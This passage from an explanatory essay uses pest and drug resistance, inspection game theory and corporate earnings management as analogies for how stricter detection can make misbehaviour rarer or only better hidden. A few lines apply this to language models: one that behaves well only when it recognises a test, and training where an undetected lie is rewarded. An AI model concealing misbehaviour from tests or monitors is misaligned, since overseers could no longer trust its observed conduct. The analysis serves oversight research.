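Tests with independent targets also make a fall in cases easier to interpret. Chlamydia cases in Denmark fell by 28% between 2022 and 2024, a bigger drop than the one that exposed the Swedish variant. Pedersen, Salado-Rasmussen and colleagues (2025), in *Chlamydia trachomatis Infections*, judged it unlikely that a new mutation was escaping the tests. Danish laboratories use three tests with independent targets, and cases fell by similar amounts across the country. The fall was also confined to younger people, whereas a mutation that escaped a test would have hidden infections in patients of any age.

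## Why do poisons and drugs breed resistance in some places and wipe out the target in others?

A malaria parasite that has lost HRP2 evades the rapid test, but drugs would still kill it if someone treated the patient. In most cases of drug and pesticide resistance, the doctor or farmer detects the target and treats it, but some of the microbes or pests survive. The failure is usually visible, because the patient stays ill or the caterpillars keep eating the crop. Resistance is therefore a looser precedent for a model that conceals misbehavior than a weed that passes for rice is. It is still worth studying because the selection follows the same arithmetic, and farmers and doctors have worked hard to prevent it.

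### How resistance spreads

Suppose an infection consists of a billion bacteria, and one in ten million carries a mutation that lets it survive an antibiotic. About 100 bacteria are then resistant before the patient takes the first pill. A few insects in a population may also carry resistance genes before they are exposed to a poison, according to *Resistance of Lepidopteran Pests to Bacillus thuringiensis Toxins*. A new mutation can also arise during treatment, but only if enough microbes survive long enough to produce one.

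The antibiotic kills nearly all the other bacteria, and the immune system often kills the remaining 100. If it doesn't, the survivors have the food and space that a billion competitors had been using, and they multiply. Biologists call this competitive release. Researchers have seen it in mice that carried both drug-sensitive and drug-resistant malaria parasites. The resistant parasites reached much higher numbers in treated mice than in untreated mice, where the sensitive ones held them back.

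Resistance often reduces fitness, much as hiding a trait puts the hider at a disadvantage. A mutation that stops a drug from binding to a protein may also make the protein work less well, so the microbe grows more slowly than its rivals when no drug is present. After treatment stops, sensitive microbes can outgrow the resistant ones, provided some survived or arrive from elsewhere. But some resistance barely reduces fitness, and further mutations can make up for the damage.

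### Mosquitoes that bite where the poison isn't

Malaria mosquitoes are a case closer to concealment. Several of the main African species prefer to bite people indoors late at night, so health programs hand out insecticide-treated bed nets and spray the walls of houses. Some mosquitoes have evolved to survive the insecticide. Others may be as easy to poison as ever but touch the insecticide less often, because they bite outdoors, before people go to bed, or after they get up. In the Solomon Islands, *Anopheles farauti* shifted towards biting outdoors in the early evening after teams sprayed houses with DDT. In villages in Benin and Senegal, researchers found *Anopheles funestus* biting after sunrise a few years after nets arrived.

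Biologists disagree about how much of this is evolution. Part of it may be only a change in proportions. If a village gets 80 bites indoors and 20 outdoors each night, and nets prevent 60 of the indoor ones, the outdoor share rises from 20% to 50% even though the number of outdoor bites stays the same. Nets can also kill off a species that bites indoors and leave behind one that always bit outdoors. And a mosquito that finds everyone under a net may wait until morning to bite, which would be flexible behavior rather than an inherited change.

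To separate these explanations, researchers need to raise the offspring of early and late biters in the same conditions and compare them, as the barnyard grass team did with its weeds. In Nigeria in the 1970s, researchers found that mosquitoes resting indoors and outdoors tended to carry different chromosome arrangements, so selection may have some inherited variation to act on. But that finding concerns where mosquitoes rest rather than when they bite, and there is little direct evidence that nets have changed inherited biting habits.

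Whether outdoor biting is a flexible response to nets or an inherited preference matters for mosquito control. Flexible mosquitoes would go back to biting indoors as soon as people stopped using nets, while an inherited preference would take generations to fade. A language model that behaves well when it recognizes a test and badly elsewhere is more like the flexible mosquito, since a single policy produces both behaviors.

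### Why a refuge slows resistance

The best natural experiment on resistance involves the pink bollworm, a moth whose caterpillars eat the seeds inside cotton bolls. Insecticide sprays hardly reach them there, but since 1996 farmers have grown cotton that makes its own insecticide, a protein from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt). The protein binds to molecules in the caterpillar's gut and opens pores in the gut wall. Caterpillars with a faulty version of one of those molecules can survive eating the plant.

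The United States, China and India all grew cotton containing the same Bt toxin, Cry1Ac. The pest pink bollworm disappeared from American cotton, began to evolve resistance in China and then lost it, and became resistant across much of India (Fabrick, Li and colleagues, 2023, *Molecular Genetic Basis of Lab- and Field-Selected Bt Resistance in Pink Bollworm*).

The main defense against resistance is a refuge, an area of ordinary cotton where caterpillars without resistance can survive. Refuges work because resistance to the toxin Cry1Ac is usually recessive, meaning a caterpillar must inherit a resistant copy of the relevant gene from each parent to survive the toxin. Fabrick and colleagues list 17 tests on American and Chinese strains in which caterpillars with only one resistant copy did no better than those with none.

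If 1% of the gene copies in a population are resistant, about one caterpillar in 10,000 has two resistant copies. Where all the cotton is Bt cotton, only those caterpillars survive, and they can mate only with one another, so all their offspring are resistant. If there is a refuge of ordinary cotton nearby, a resistant moth almost always mates with an ordinary one. Their offspring have one resistant copy each and die if they hatch on Bt cotton.

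The size of the effect is easy to calculate if we assume that the moths mate at random, resistance does not reduce fitness, and the toxin kills every caterpillar that is not resistant.

| Refuge | Copies needed to survive | Resistant share of gene copies after one generation, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Two | 1.03% |
| 5% | Two | 1.19% |
| 25% | One | 3.8% |

A refuge helps much less in the last row because the offspring of mixed matings survive on Bt cotton too. The dose matters because a caterpillar with one resistant copy may survive a weak dose even if resistance is recessive at a high one.

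With no fitness cost, a refuge can slow resistance but not reverse it. For resistance to decline, what resistant caterpillars lose on ordinary cotton has to outweigh what they gain on Bt cotton:

refuge share × fitness cost > Bt share × resistant caterpillars' survival on Bt cotton

Survival here is relative to that of ordinary caterpillars on ordinary cotton. A larger refuge helps on both sides of the inequality, because more caterpillars feed where resistance is a disadvantage, and resistant caterpillars have less Bt cotton to feed on.

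### One pest in three countries

| | Ordinary cotton | Other measures | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (Arizona) | Over 25% until 2005, later under 5% | Sterile moths from 2006, cotton with two toxins | Eradication |
| China (Yangtze valley) | 12% in 2009, 25–27% in 2011–15 | None required | Early resistance, then restored susceptibility |
| India | 6% in 2019, although the rules required at least 20% | Cotton with two toxins from 2006 | Widespread resistance to both toxins by 2015 |

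Arizona required refuges, and most growers planted them. The toxin also killed virtually every caterpillar without resistance, and the pest stayed susceptible from 1997 to 2005. The authorities then released huge numbers of sterile moths and let growers plant only Bt cotton, without refuges.

*Advances and Challenges of Using the Sterile Insect Technique* (Marec and Vreysen, 2019) explains how releasing sterile insects controls moth pests. Workers breed the insect in bulk, sterilize it with radiation and release it to compete for mates, and wild females that mate with sterile males have no offspring. Sterilizing moths takes 350–500 gray of radiation, compared with an average of about 63 for fruit flies, and a dose that large makes them poor competitors. So many programs use a lower dose that leaves males partly fertile but makes their offspring even less fertile.

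Sterile moths serve the same purpose as a refuge, because a rare resistant moth will probably mate with one of them, but they don't produce caterpillars that eat the cotton. Quan and Wu (2023) report in *Managing Practical Resistance of Lepidopteran Pests to Bt Cotton in China* that monitors in Arizona found no caterpillars on cotton from 2010 to 2018 and no wild moths from 2013. In 2018 the government declared the pest eradicated from the cotton-growing areas of the continental United States. Planting almost nothing but Bt cotton would normally favor resistance strongly, but here the population disappeared before resistance could spread.

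China did not require refuges of ordinary cotton. It relied on maize, soybeans and other crops to shelter the main target pest, the cotton bollworm, which eats many plants. But the pink bollworm in the Yangtze valley eats almost nothing but cotton. For *Increased Frequency of Pink Bollworm Resistance to Bt Toxin Cry1Ac in China*, Wan, Huang and colleagues (2012) exposed caterpillars from the valley to a dose that kills nearly all susceptible ones. In 2005–07 none of the 24 populations they tested had any survivors, but in 2008–10, 15 of 27 did. This was an early warning, since the median survival rate was still only 1.6% and nobody had reported that Bt cotton had stopped controlling the pest.

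Farmers then created a refuge without intending to. Seed companies were crossing Bt cotton with high-yielding ordinary cotton. Because workers had to pollinate the plants by hand, this seed cost about 35% more than the second-generation seed, which the hybrids produced by pollinating themselves. Farmers increasingly bought the second generation instead. Each hybrid has one copy of the toxin gene, so a quarter of its offspring inherit none, and a field sown with second-generation seed is about one-quarter ordinary cotton, scattered at random. Quan and Wu report that second-generation seed rose from about 16% of the valley's cotton in 2004–09 to 59% afterwards, and that the total refuge almost doubled, from 12% in 2009 to 23% in 2010.

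In 2011–15 no pink bollworm caterpillars survived the test dose. *Hybridizing transgenic Bt cotton with non-Bt cotton counters resistance in pink bollworm* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2017) compared 11 years of monitoring at 17 sites with a computer model and found that resistance rose and fell as the model predicted. The study had no comparison region that kept its old seed, so the evidence that hybrid seed countered resistance comes from the timing and the model.

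The model also relies on resistance having a fitness cost, and the evidence on that is mixed. In the 2012 study, a strain bred for resistance survived slightly better than a susceptible strain on ordinary cotton bolls (56% against 49%), but the difference could be due to chance. The test lasted only three weeks, too short to detect harm to mating, egg-laying or survival over winter. The resistant strain's survival on Bt bolls was 2.8% of its survival on ordinary ones. If that ratio held in the fields, then by the inequality resistance would decline if its fitness cost exceeded about 8% with a 25% refuge, or about 21% with a 12% refuge. The real thresholds were probably higher, because the strain still included many caterpillars with little resistance and the plants make less toxin late in the season.

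India required refuges, but few farmers planted them. Seed companies sold 450 grams of Bt seed together with 120 grams of ordinary seed for refuges, but most farmers left out the ordinary seed because pests would damage the plants. A farmer who plants a refuge accepts that damage but shares the benefit of delayed resistance with everyone nearby. Researchers found resistance to the Bt toxin Cry1Ac in a pest population from the state of Gujarat in 2008, and no major change in management followed. By 2015, practical resistance to cotton with two toxins was widespread. Tabashnik and Carrière's *Surge in insect resistance to transgenic crops and prospects for sustainability* defines practical resistance as more than half of a population being resistant and the crop protecting itself less well in the field.

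Indian populations of the pink bollworm might have evolved resistance because they had more genetic variation for selection to act on. The species probably came from in or near India and reached the other two countries much later. Fabrick and colleagues reject this explanation because resistance to Cry1Ac involves mutations in the same gene in all three countries. That shows resistance was possible everywhere, but not that it was equally common at the start. However, resistance was already relatively common in Arizona when Bt cotton arrived, and it still failed to spread there. Within India, another pest, the cotton bollworm, has not evolved practical resistance. It lives on many other plants there, which act as refuges whether or not farmers cooperate.

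Places differed in dose as well as in refuges. In both China and India, appreciable numbers of susceptible caterpillars survived on Bt cotton, so the dose was too low for refuges to work at their best. *Global Patterns of Insect Resistance to Transgenic Bt Crops* (2023) concludes that sufficiently large refuges can make up for some other unfavorable conditions, and China's recovery fits that conclusion.

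The Chinese method also avoids the problem of compliance, because farmers choose the mixed seed for its price and yield. Planting some ordinary cotton also costs them less than one might expect, because Bt cotton reduces the number of caterpillars on ordinary cotton too. In a separate study of the Yangtze valley, Wan, Huang and colleagues found a 95% reduction after 11 years. Bruce Tabashnik, an entomologist who worked on the seed-mix study, said of the method in *Reversing pest resistance to biotech cotton* (2017), "Whether it works elsewhere remains to be determined." The method suits pink bollworm because its caterpillars rarely move between plants. A caterpillar that did move could eat from both kinds of plant and take in only a partial dose.

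### Why two drugs can work where one fails

Doctors can't leave part of a patient untreated as a refuge for tuberculosis, but they can make resistance much less likely by using several drugs at once. Suppose one microbe in 10⁷ resists drug A and one in 10⁷ resists drug B. If the two kinds of resistance are independent, the share that resists both is:

1/10⁷ × 1/10⁷ = 1/10¹⁴

An infection of 10⁹ microbes would contain about 100 that resist A and 100 that resist B. The chance that it contains even one that resists both is about 1 in 100,000, so each drug kills the microbes that would have survived the other.

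When doctors first treated tuberculosis with streptomycin alone, in the 1940s, many patients improved and then relapsed with resistant bacteria. Adding a second drug made resistance much less common, and a standard course now starts with four. HIV is harder to contain because an untreated person produces roughly ten billion new virus particles a day, with frequent copying errors, so mutants that resist any one drug probably exist before treatment begins. Combinations of three drugs, which came into wide use in 1996, suppress the virus enough that it has little chance to produce new mutants. But dormant copies remain in some cells, and the infection usually returns if the patient stops taking the drugs.

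The arithmetic fails if one mutation protects against both drugs, which is called cross-resistance. Some bacteria, for example, have pumps that expel several antibiotics. If one in ten of the microbes that resist A also resists B, the share that resists both is one in 10⁸, a million times higher than before. The infection of 10⁹ microbes would then contain about ten of them. Similarly, a single mutation let the Swedish chlamydia strain escape two companies' tests.

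Even when the drugs are independent, uneven dosing can let microbes acquire two resistance mutations one after the other that would almost never have occurred together. Suppose the patient runs out of B, or B doesn't reach some part of the body. Microbes that resist A can then multiply to 10⁹, and about 100 of those will also resist B.

India's cotton with two toxins failed even though resistance to one toxin gives little protection against the other. Fabrick and colleagues report that caterpillars bred or selected for resistance to Cry1Ac needed on average only 1.7 times the usual dose of the second toxin, Cry2Ab, to kill them. But farmers had grown cotton with Cry1Ac alone for several years before the two-toxin cotton was introduced. Once half the caterpillars in a field resist Cry1Ac, only Cry2Ab can kill that half, and half of the caterpillars that resist Cry2Ab will resist both toxins.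 *Operationalizing insect resistance management for commercialized Bt crops* (Yan, Jing and Wang, 2026) warns that crops with several toxins can become "selection traps" when one of the toxins is already failing.

The toxin dose was also uneven. *Segregation of Cry Genes in the Seeds Produced by F1 Bollgard® II* (Mahesh and Muralimohan, 2022) tested six Indian hybrids and found that seeds on the same plant can inherit different toxin genes. In three of the hybrids, the genes followed the standard pattern for two independent genes, in which nine seeds in 16 carry both toxins, three only the first, three only the second and one neither. The caterpillars eat the seeds, so one that resists a single toxin may find seeds it can survive on. But Chinese hybrids also produce some seeds without toxin, so this cannot by itself explain why India did worse.

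Some Indian farmers are now looking for a third toxin. *25% of cotton acres in India now grows illegal seed* (Jha, 2026) describes a study, supported by two seed-industry associations, that found the Vip3A gene in nearly 42% of the cotton samples tested. India has never approved this insecticidal gene. The study also reported rising demand in Rajasthan for illegal seed to fight pink bollworm. Vip3A is unlikely to solve that problem, because its protein is not very effective against this pest.

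## What does game theory predict when inspection is imperfect?

A bookkeeper who plans to steal can read the audit rules beforehand and hide the first theft. People can therefore conceal wrongdoing before an auditor has caught anyone, whereas barnyard grass came to look like rice over generations, as weeders missed the plants that resembled it most. But the bookkeeper can also decide that the theft isn't worth the risk and stay honest.

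The economist Gary Becker built a theory of crime on this kind of choice in 1968. As Sanchirico (2006) summarizes it in *Detection Avoidance*, a potential offender weighs the gain from an offense against the chance of getting caught and the size of the penalty. A fine only moves money from the offender to the government, whereas catching people takes labor and equipment, so the cheapest way to deter crime would be to catch offenders rarely and fine them heavily. In 1972 Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied similar reasoning to taxpayers deciding how much income to declare.

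In these theories, an offender treats the chance of getting caught as fixed. But an inspector responds to what people do. Game theory deals with situations like this, where each side's best choice depends on the other's.

### The inspection game

Suppose someone who breaks a rule gains *b* = 10 if undetected and loses *f* = 40 if caught. An inspector loses *c* = 5 for each case checked and *h* = 50 for each undetected violation. For now, a check always catches a violation and prevents the harm.

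| | Inspector checks | Inspector doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| Person violates | Person −40, inspector −5 | Person +10, inspector −50 |
| Person complies | Person 0, inspector −5 | Person 0, inspector 0 |

No cell of the table is stable. If people violate, the inspector wants to check. If the inspector checks, people want to comply, which makes checking a waste of money. Once the inspector stops checking, people want to violate again.

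The two sides can reach a balance only if each is unpredictable. People are indifferent between violating and complying when the expected gain equals the expected loss:

(1 − inspection rate) × *b* = inspection rate × *f*, so inspection rate = *b* ÷ (*b* + *f*) = 10 ÷ 50 = 20%

The inspector is indifferent when a check costs as much as the harm it prevents on average:

*c* = violation rate × *h*, so violation rate = *c* ÷ *h* = 5 ÷ 50 = 10%

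This is called a mixed equilibrium, because each side mixes its two options and neither can do better by changing its own mix. A violation rate of 10% can describe one person who violates a tenth of the time or a population in which one person in ten does. Tsebelis (1989) argues in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis* that players don't have to calculate well, since people who switch to whichever option has been giving better results can sustain the same equilibrium. In simple models of that kind of learning, though, the rates tend to circle the equilibrium instead of settling there.

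### Why a bigger fine may not reduce violations

If the fine doubles to 80, the inspection rate falls to 10 ÷ 90, or about 11%. The violation rate stays at 10%, because the fine does not appear in its formula. People violate less at first, but the inspector then finds fewer violations and cuts back until violating is as attractive as before. Tsebelis drew this conclusion from a game between drivers and traffic police, and extended it to regulators, international sanctions and managers supervising their staff. Rewarding compliance also lowers the inspection rate and leaves the violation rate unchanged. The way to reduce violations is to change the inspector's payoffs. If a check cost 2.5 instead of 5, the violation rate would fall to 5%.

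Tsebelis offered some indirect evidence that penalties have no effect on crime. Studies had established that more frequent enforcement reduces crime, but a 1978 review for the National Academy of Sciences found the evidence on deterrence too weak to support firm policy conclusions. This is weak support for his claim, since we would also expect weak evidence if penalties had a real effect that was difficult to measure.

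The result also depends on how the game is set up. *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?* (Hirshleifer and Rasmusen, 1992) showed that it fails when the policy-maker moves first. When both sides move at once, it holds only if their options are discrete, such as checking or not checking, and the change in payoffs is small enough. A reward for compliance above 10, for example, would make people comply even if nobody ever checked. In the published exchange *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis, 1990), Bianco objected that the game should be repeated. An inspector who will face the same people next year has a reason to keep checking even when violations are rare.

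An inspector may also be unable to inspect less often. If a law fixes the inspection rate at 20%, doubling the fine makes violations unprofitable on average, and people who understand the odds will stop. Tsebelis's result is therefore best taken as a warning about inspectors who can inspect less often when they stop finding violations.

### When inspections miss violations

Now suppose that a check catches a violation only with probability *d*. Both rates rise:

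inspection rate = *b* ÷ (*d* × (*b* + *f*)), and violation rate = *c* ÷ (*d* × *h*)

If *d* is 0.5, the inspector checks 40% of cases instead of 20%, and 20% of people violate instead of 10%. The inspector has to check twice as often to keep a violator's chance of being caught the same. Violations have to be twice as common before checking is worthwhile, because each check is half as likely to catch one.

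The inspector could not tell from the records that violations had doubled. With a perfect detector, 10% of people violate and every check on a violator succeeds, so 10% of checks find something. With the weaker detector, 20% violate and half of the checks on them succeed, so again 10% of checks find something. Similarly, the blue jays' success rate hardly changed while the moths became harder to see.

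False alarms weaken deterrence too, because they punish people who comply. If one in ten checks on innocent people led to the fine, the inspector in this example would have to check about 48% of cases to make complying as attractive as violating.

### When violators can pay to hide

So far the violator has had no influence over the detector. Suppose a violator can now pay a concealment cost of 3 to cut the chance that a check succeeds from 50% to 10%. The table shows what each kind of violation is worth on average. Complying is worth zero.

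| Inspection rate | Visible violation | Hidden violation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 7 |
| 15% | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| 40% | 0 | 5 |
| 100% | −15 | 2 |

Hiding a violation isn't worth the money when the inspection rate is below 15%. Above that rate, hiding is the better way to violate, and it remains profitable even if the inspector checks every case, so no inspection rate deters violations. Checking 40% of cases is enough to make visible violations unprofitable, but here it only leads people to hide them. The inspector doesn't gain from checking either, because a check on a hidden violation costs 5 and prevents an average of 10% × 50 = 5 in harm.

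The fifth condition for hidden variants to keep growing in number was that concealing the trait reduces the payoff by less than giving it up would. In this example, when the inspection rate is 100%, a hidden violation has a payoff of 5 before subtracting the loss from concealment, so hiding is worthwhile if that loss is less than 5. At a 40% inspection rate, the limit rises to 8. Researchers have trained language models with similar payoffs, in which an undetected lie received a higher reward than honesty and a detected lie received a lower one.

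A larger fine makes hiding more attractive. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, showed that the highest possible fine is not necessarily the best one, because offenders spend money to avoid detection. In Sanchirico's illustration, an offender who faces a $100,000 fine gains $1,000 by reducing the chance of detection by one percentage point. Doubling the fine raises that gain to $2,000, so the offender will pay for concealment that was too expensive before. In the example with a concealment cost of 3, people start to hide at an inspection rate of 15% when the fine is 40, but at about 8% when it is 80.

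But larger penalties still deter some people, so a bigger fine can both reduce violations and lead the remaining violators to hide what they do. Imagine 100 people, half of whom would gain 3 from a violation and half 10. The inspector always checks 10% of them. With a fine of 40, all 100 violate visibly, and about 5 get caught. With a fine of 80, the 50 who would gain 3 comply, and the other 50 pay to hide their violations. On average, only 0.5 of those 50 get caught, or one in 100, compared with one in 20 under the smaller fine.

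Recorded cases therefore fall by 90%, while violations fall by only half. The hidden share of violations rises from zero to 100%, an enrichment that involves no inheritance.

Sanchirico points out that punishing concealment as well as the underlying violation gives people a reason to conceal the concealment. For penalties alone to work, the penalty for a cover-up would have to exceed the penalty it helps someone avoid, and the penalty for covering up the cover-up would have to be higher still. American sentencing guidelines tend to do the opposite.

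Sanchirico prefers to make each dollar spent on concealment less effective. Investigators can use notes while they question a witness who has none, which makes a detailed false story hard to keep straight. They can also offer deals that tempt employees to keep secret copies of documents their employer wants destroyed. In the example, if better methods raised the chance of catching a hidden violation from 10% to 35%, checking just over 40% of cases would deter both kinds of violation. But making concealment harder can backfire if violators respond by putting more effort into it.

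Concealment can be a burden even when nobody punishes it. Managers who avoid writing things down forget what they agreed, and a liar has to check a story for the same holes an investigator would look for. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen dismissed some of its shredding staff to save money. By June 2001, its accountants working on Enron, the energy company that collapsed in a fraud scandal, were surrounded by papers they should have shredded under the firm's policy.

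### When to announce inspections and when to keep them secret

In the basic game with a perfect detector, the inspector loses an average of 5 per person, whether from checks or from undetected harm. If the inspector could make a binding promise to check 21% of cases, violating would lose money on average, so everyone would comply and the checks would cost only 21% × 5 = 1.05 per person. With the doubled fine, a promise to check 12% would be enough. The bigger fine would save on inspections but wouldn't reduce violations, which would already be at zero.

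Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, use "leadership" to mean that the inspector announces a strategy and commits to it. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, proved for a broad class of games that a player who can lead this way does at least as well as when both sides choose at once. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, found that announcing the inspection procedure leads to legal behavior under reasonable assumptions, even if there are false alarms. But commitment can't help if no inspection rate deters violations, as when violators could hide by giving up 3 units of payoff.

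The promise is hard to keep because once everyone complies, each check costs 5 and finds nothing, so the inspector is tempted to skip it. Ahmadzadeh (2026), in *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment*, notes that promises involving chance are especially hard to enforce. An inspector who promised to check 21% of cases and checked 15 out of 100 could blame bad luck. In Ahmadzadeh's model, a regulator sets pollution limits for a firm whose technology the regulator can learn only by inspecting. Random inspection helps a regulator who can commit to both the limits and the inspections. A regulator who can commit to only one of them does best with a fixed rule about which reports trigger an inspection.

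Announcing where inspections happen is different from announcing how often. In 2006, the economist Edward Lazear analyzed whether to announce the locations, using police and speeding drivers as an example. Suppose a road has 100 stretches, and speeding on each has the payoffs of the basic game, so a 20% chance of getting caught is enough to deter it. With 10 patrols in secret places, the chance is only 10%, and drivers speed everywhere. If the police announce where the patrols are, drivers slow down on those 10 stretches. With 25 patrols, secrecy deters speeding on the whole road, while announcing the locations leaves 75 stretches unprotected. Secrecy therefore deters more speeding when there are enough patrols to deter it everywhere, and disclosure deters more when there aren't.

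Timing raises the same problem. In a trial in Chilean fish markets, predictable inspections worked less well. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014) studied an inspector who has a limited number of visits to spread over a longer period, while the other side can count them. For example, a factory might be able to break a rule once in two months, while the inspector has one visit. If the factory knows which month the visit will come in, it can safely violate in the other. Suppose the factory gains 10 from an undetected violation and loses 40 if caught. The inspector should then visit in the first month with a probability of one in six, and otherwise in the second. The factory expects to gain about 1.67 whether it violates immediately or waits and violates in the second month only if the visit has been used.

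If the inspector can commit to that schedule, any violation by the factory comes after the last visit. Von Stengel also found that the inspector doesn't need to know how many violations have gone unnoticed to follow the best schedule. But the model assumes that a visit always catches a violation in progress.

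## Do audits make fraud rarer or only subtler?

In the inspection game, stricter checks lead some people to comply and others to hide what they do. Company accounts offer a large-scale test of which happens. In 2001 and 2002, Enron, WorldCom and many other American companies turned out to have published misleading accounts. Congress responded in July 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Crews and Wilson explain in *Sarbanes-Oxley and earnings quality* that the Act created a board to oversee auditors, limited the other services that auditors can sell to the companies they audit, and made chief executives vouch personally for the accounts.

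Proven frauds are only the ones somebody caught, so counting them before and after the Act would not tell us much. Researchers instead study earnings management, which means steering reported profit towards a target. Much of it is legal, so the evidence concerns a practice that is related to fraud but milder.

### Two ways to reach a profit target

A company's profit differs from the cash it takes in because accountants usually record a sale when the company makes it, even if the customer pays later. Accruals are the entries that account for the difference, and many depend on estimates.

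Suppose a company is heading for a profit of $9.8 million and its managers use accrual-based earnings management to report $10 million. Customers owe the company $10 million, and it has counted $500,000 as a cost because it expects 5% of that debt to go unpaid. The managers lower the estimate to 3%, which cuts the cost to $300,000 and raises profit to $10 million. No cash has moved, and if 5% does go unpaid, the extra $200,000 loss will reduce a later year's profit.

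The managers could instead cancel a research project that would have cost $200,000 this year. Profit again reaches $10 million, but every figure in the accounts is accurate. If the project would have brought in $260,000, the company ends up $60,000 poorer. This is called real earnings management because it changes the company's operations. Managers can also offer discounts to bring sales forward, or make more goods than they need, which spreads the factory's fixed costs over more units and lowers the reported cost of each unit sold.

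If the underlying trait is reporting profits that mislead investors, changing an accounting estimate is the visible variant and cutting research is the hidden one. An auditor can challenge an estimate but has no say over how much a company spends on research. Even when the cut is visible, the auditor can't see why the company made it.

### What changed after 2002

*Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) reported that accrual-based earnings management rose steadily from 1987 until the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and then fell, while real earnings management declined before the Act and rose afterwards. The paper's 2007 manuscript covers 8,157 non-financial companies from 1987 to 2005, with 87,217 company-years in total.

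Nobody can observe earnings management directly, so they looked for companies whose figures were unusual for their industry and year. For accruals, the calculation was:

unusual accruals = (profit − operating cash flow) − accruals predicted from revenue growth and fixed assets

They expressed each term as a share of the previous year's assets. They ignored whether the result was positive or negative, because an accrual that inflates one year's profit reduces a later year's. For real management, they used the same approach to estimate unusual levels of cash flow, production costs and discretionary spending, which includes research, advertising and overheads.

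Unusual accruals grew by about 0.3% of assets a year. They were 2.7 percentage points above that trend in 2000–01 and 1.5 points below it in 2002–05, which implies a drop from about 12% of assets in 2001 to about 8% in 2002. Most of the drop was in accruals that raised profit. After the Act, production costs rose to 3.2 points above their trend and discretionary spending fell to 1.1 points below its trend, as one would expect if managers were overproducing and cutting research.

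Cohen and colleagues also looked at companies that just reached a target, since these are the most likely to have managed their earnings. Among companies that barely avoided a loss, unusual accruals that raised profit averaged 7.3% of assets before the Act and 5.2% after it. The average fell from 4.8% to 2.9% among companies that barely matched or beat the previous year's profit, and from 3.2% to 2.4% among those that met analysts' forecasts or beat them by no more than a cent a share. A combined measure of real earnings management rose in all three groups.

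### Did the law cause the switch?

The scandals could have changed managers' behavior without any new law, because investors and auditors became more suspicious and prosecutors were charging executives. Cohen and colleagues therefore declined to credit the Act alone. Better evidence comes from comparing companies that faced different rules during the same scandals. Crews and Wilson describe a 2010 study by Iliev, which compared companies just above and just below $75 million in market value, the threshold for one of the Act's main audit requirements. Those just above it had significantly lower unusual accruals. Another study found that accruals fell at Canadian companies also listed in the United States, which had to obey the Act, compared with those listed only in Canada. So the law probably reduced accrual management, but these comparisons do not show that it increased real earnings management.

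The economy was also weak in 2001, and struggling companies write down assets and cut budgets for ordinary reasons. *Trends in Earnings Management and Informativeness of Earnings Announcements*, an earlier draft of the study, found that the increase before the Act was mainly in poorly performing industries. The later manuscript adjusts for economic growth and still finds a fall in accruals after the Act. But once it also adjusts for executives' pay, the scandal years no longer stand out. Stock options had reached as much as 45% of top executives' pay in 2001, which gave them a strong reason to keep the share price up.

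The estimates may be wrong. When Cohen and colleagues read the financial statements of 12 companies with very large unusual accruals, they found that more than half had written down assets or recorded restructuring charges, which may have been honest. But all but one of the companies involved in accounting scandals ranked near the top for unusual accruals in 2000–01, so the measure seems to detect some manipulation.

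The combined measure of real management is harder to trust. It adds up unusual cash flow, production costs and discretionary spending, so a company that raised its costs by overproducing and lowered its spending by cutting research could get an ordinary score. The measure was also well above its trend in 2000–01, before the Act. Companies that had just reached a target scored lower on it than other companies, both before and after 2002. The separate figures for production costs and discretionary spending are better evidence of a switch.

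Cohen and colleagues also found that companies with more unusual accruals did less real earnings management, and took this as a sign that managers substitute one for the other. Some of that relationship is arithmetic, because accruals are profit minus cash flow, and cash flow is also part of the measure of real earnings management.

Pincus, Wu and Hwang (2020), in *Did Accrual Earnings Management Decline and Real Earnings Management Increase Post-SOX?*, had "mixed success" in reproducing the study's original results. They also repeated it with other samples, definitions and models, and extended it beyond 2005. Their results supported many of its conclusions, but the fall in accrual management and the rise in real management depended on some design choices, and substitution between the two was weaker after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Espahbodi, Espahbodi and Kose (2021), in *Earnings management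 in the short- and long-term post-regulation periods*, studied the years 1996 to 2018 and found that both kinds fell at first, which contradicts the idea that firms switched from one to the other. Accrual management later returned to its old level.

Even the fall in accruals may be partly an illusion. Crews and Wilson cite a 2020 study by Kama and Melumad, which suggests that companies learned to disguise accruals by managing how they turn into cash. For example, a company that has booked a doubtful sale could sell the unpaid invoice to a lender, so that the original sale shows up as cash received and no longer looks like an unusual accrual. On balance, accrual management probably did fall for some years after 2002, but the evidence that real management replaced it is weaker.

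### How managers choose between them

Zang (2012), in *Evidence on the Trade-Off between Real Activities Manipulation and Accrual-Based Earnings Management*, found that managers choose between manipulating accruals and manipulating operations according to the relative cost of each. Suppose managers need to inflate profit by $200,000, and the cost of each method rises with the square of the amount. If the two methods are equally expensive, the cheapest plan is to get $100,000 from each. If stricter audits triple the cost of using accruals, the cheapest plan is to get $50,000 from accruals and $150,000 from operations. Accrual manipulation falls by half, but profit is still inflated by $200,000.

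But the total cost of reaching the target has risen by 50%, so some managers will decide to miss it. A tougher audit can therefore reduce manipulation overall while increasing the kind auditors can't stop, much as a bigger fine did in the game where violators could pay to hide.

Managers have to change operations during the financial year but can adjust accruals after it ends, according to a summary of the research by Zang's university (HKUST, 2013). Zang found that they set accruals based on how much real manipulation they had already achieved. The two methods can therefore offset each other from year to year even when the law stays the same.

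### Was the substitute worse?

Many managers seem willing to meet profit targets by changing business decisions, even at some loss to the company. In a 2005 survey quoted by Cohen and colleagues, 80% of participants said they would cut research, advertising or maintenance to meet a profit target. More than half said they would delay a new project, even if it meant a small loss of value.

Real management probably does a company more damage per dollar of extra profit than changing an estimate does, because changing an estimate doesn't cancel any research. *The Economic Effects of Earnings Management Pre- and Post-SOX* found that the increase in real management lowered companies' value and that investors were slow to notice. Crews and Wilson also describe a 2016 study in which unusual operations became a better predictor of share-price crashes after the Act, while unusual accruals became a worse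 one.

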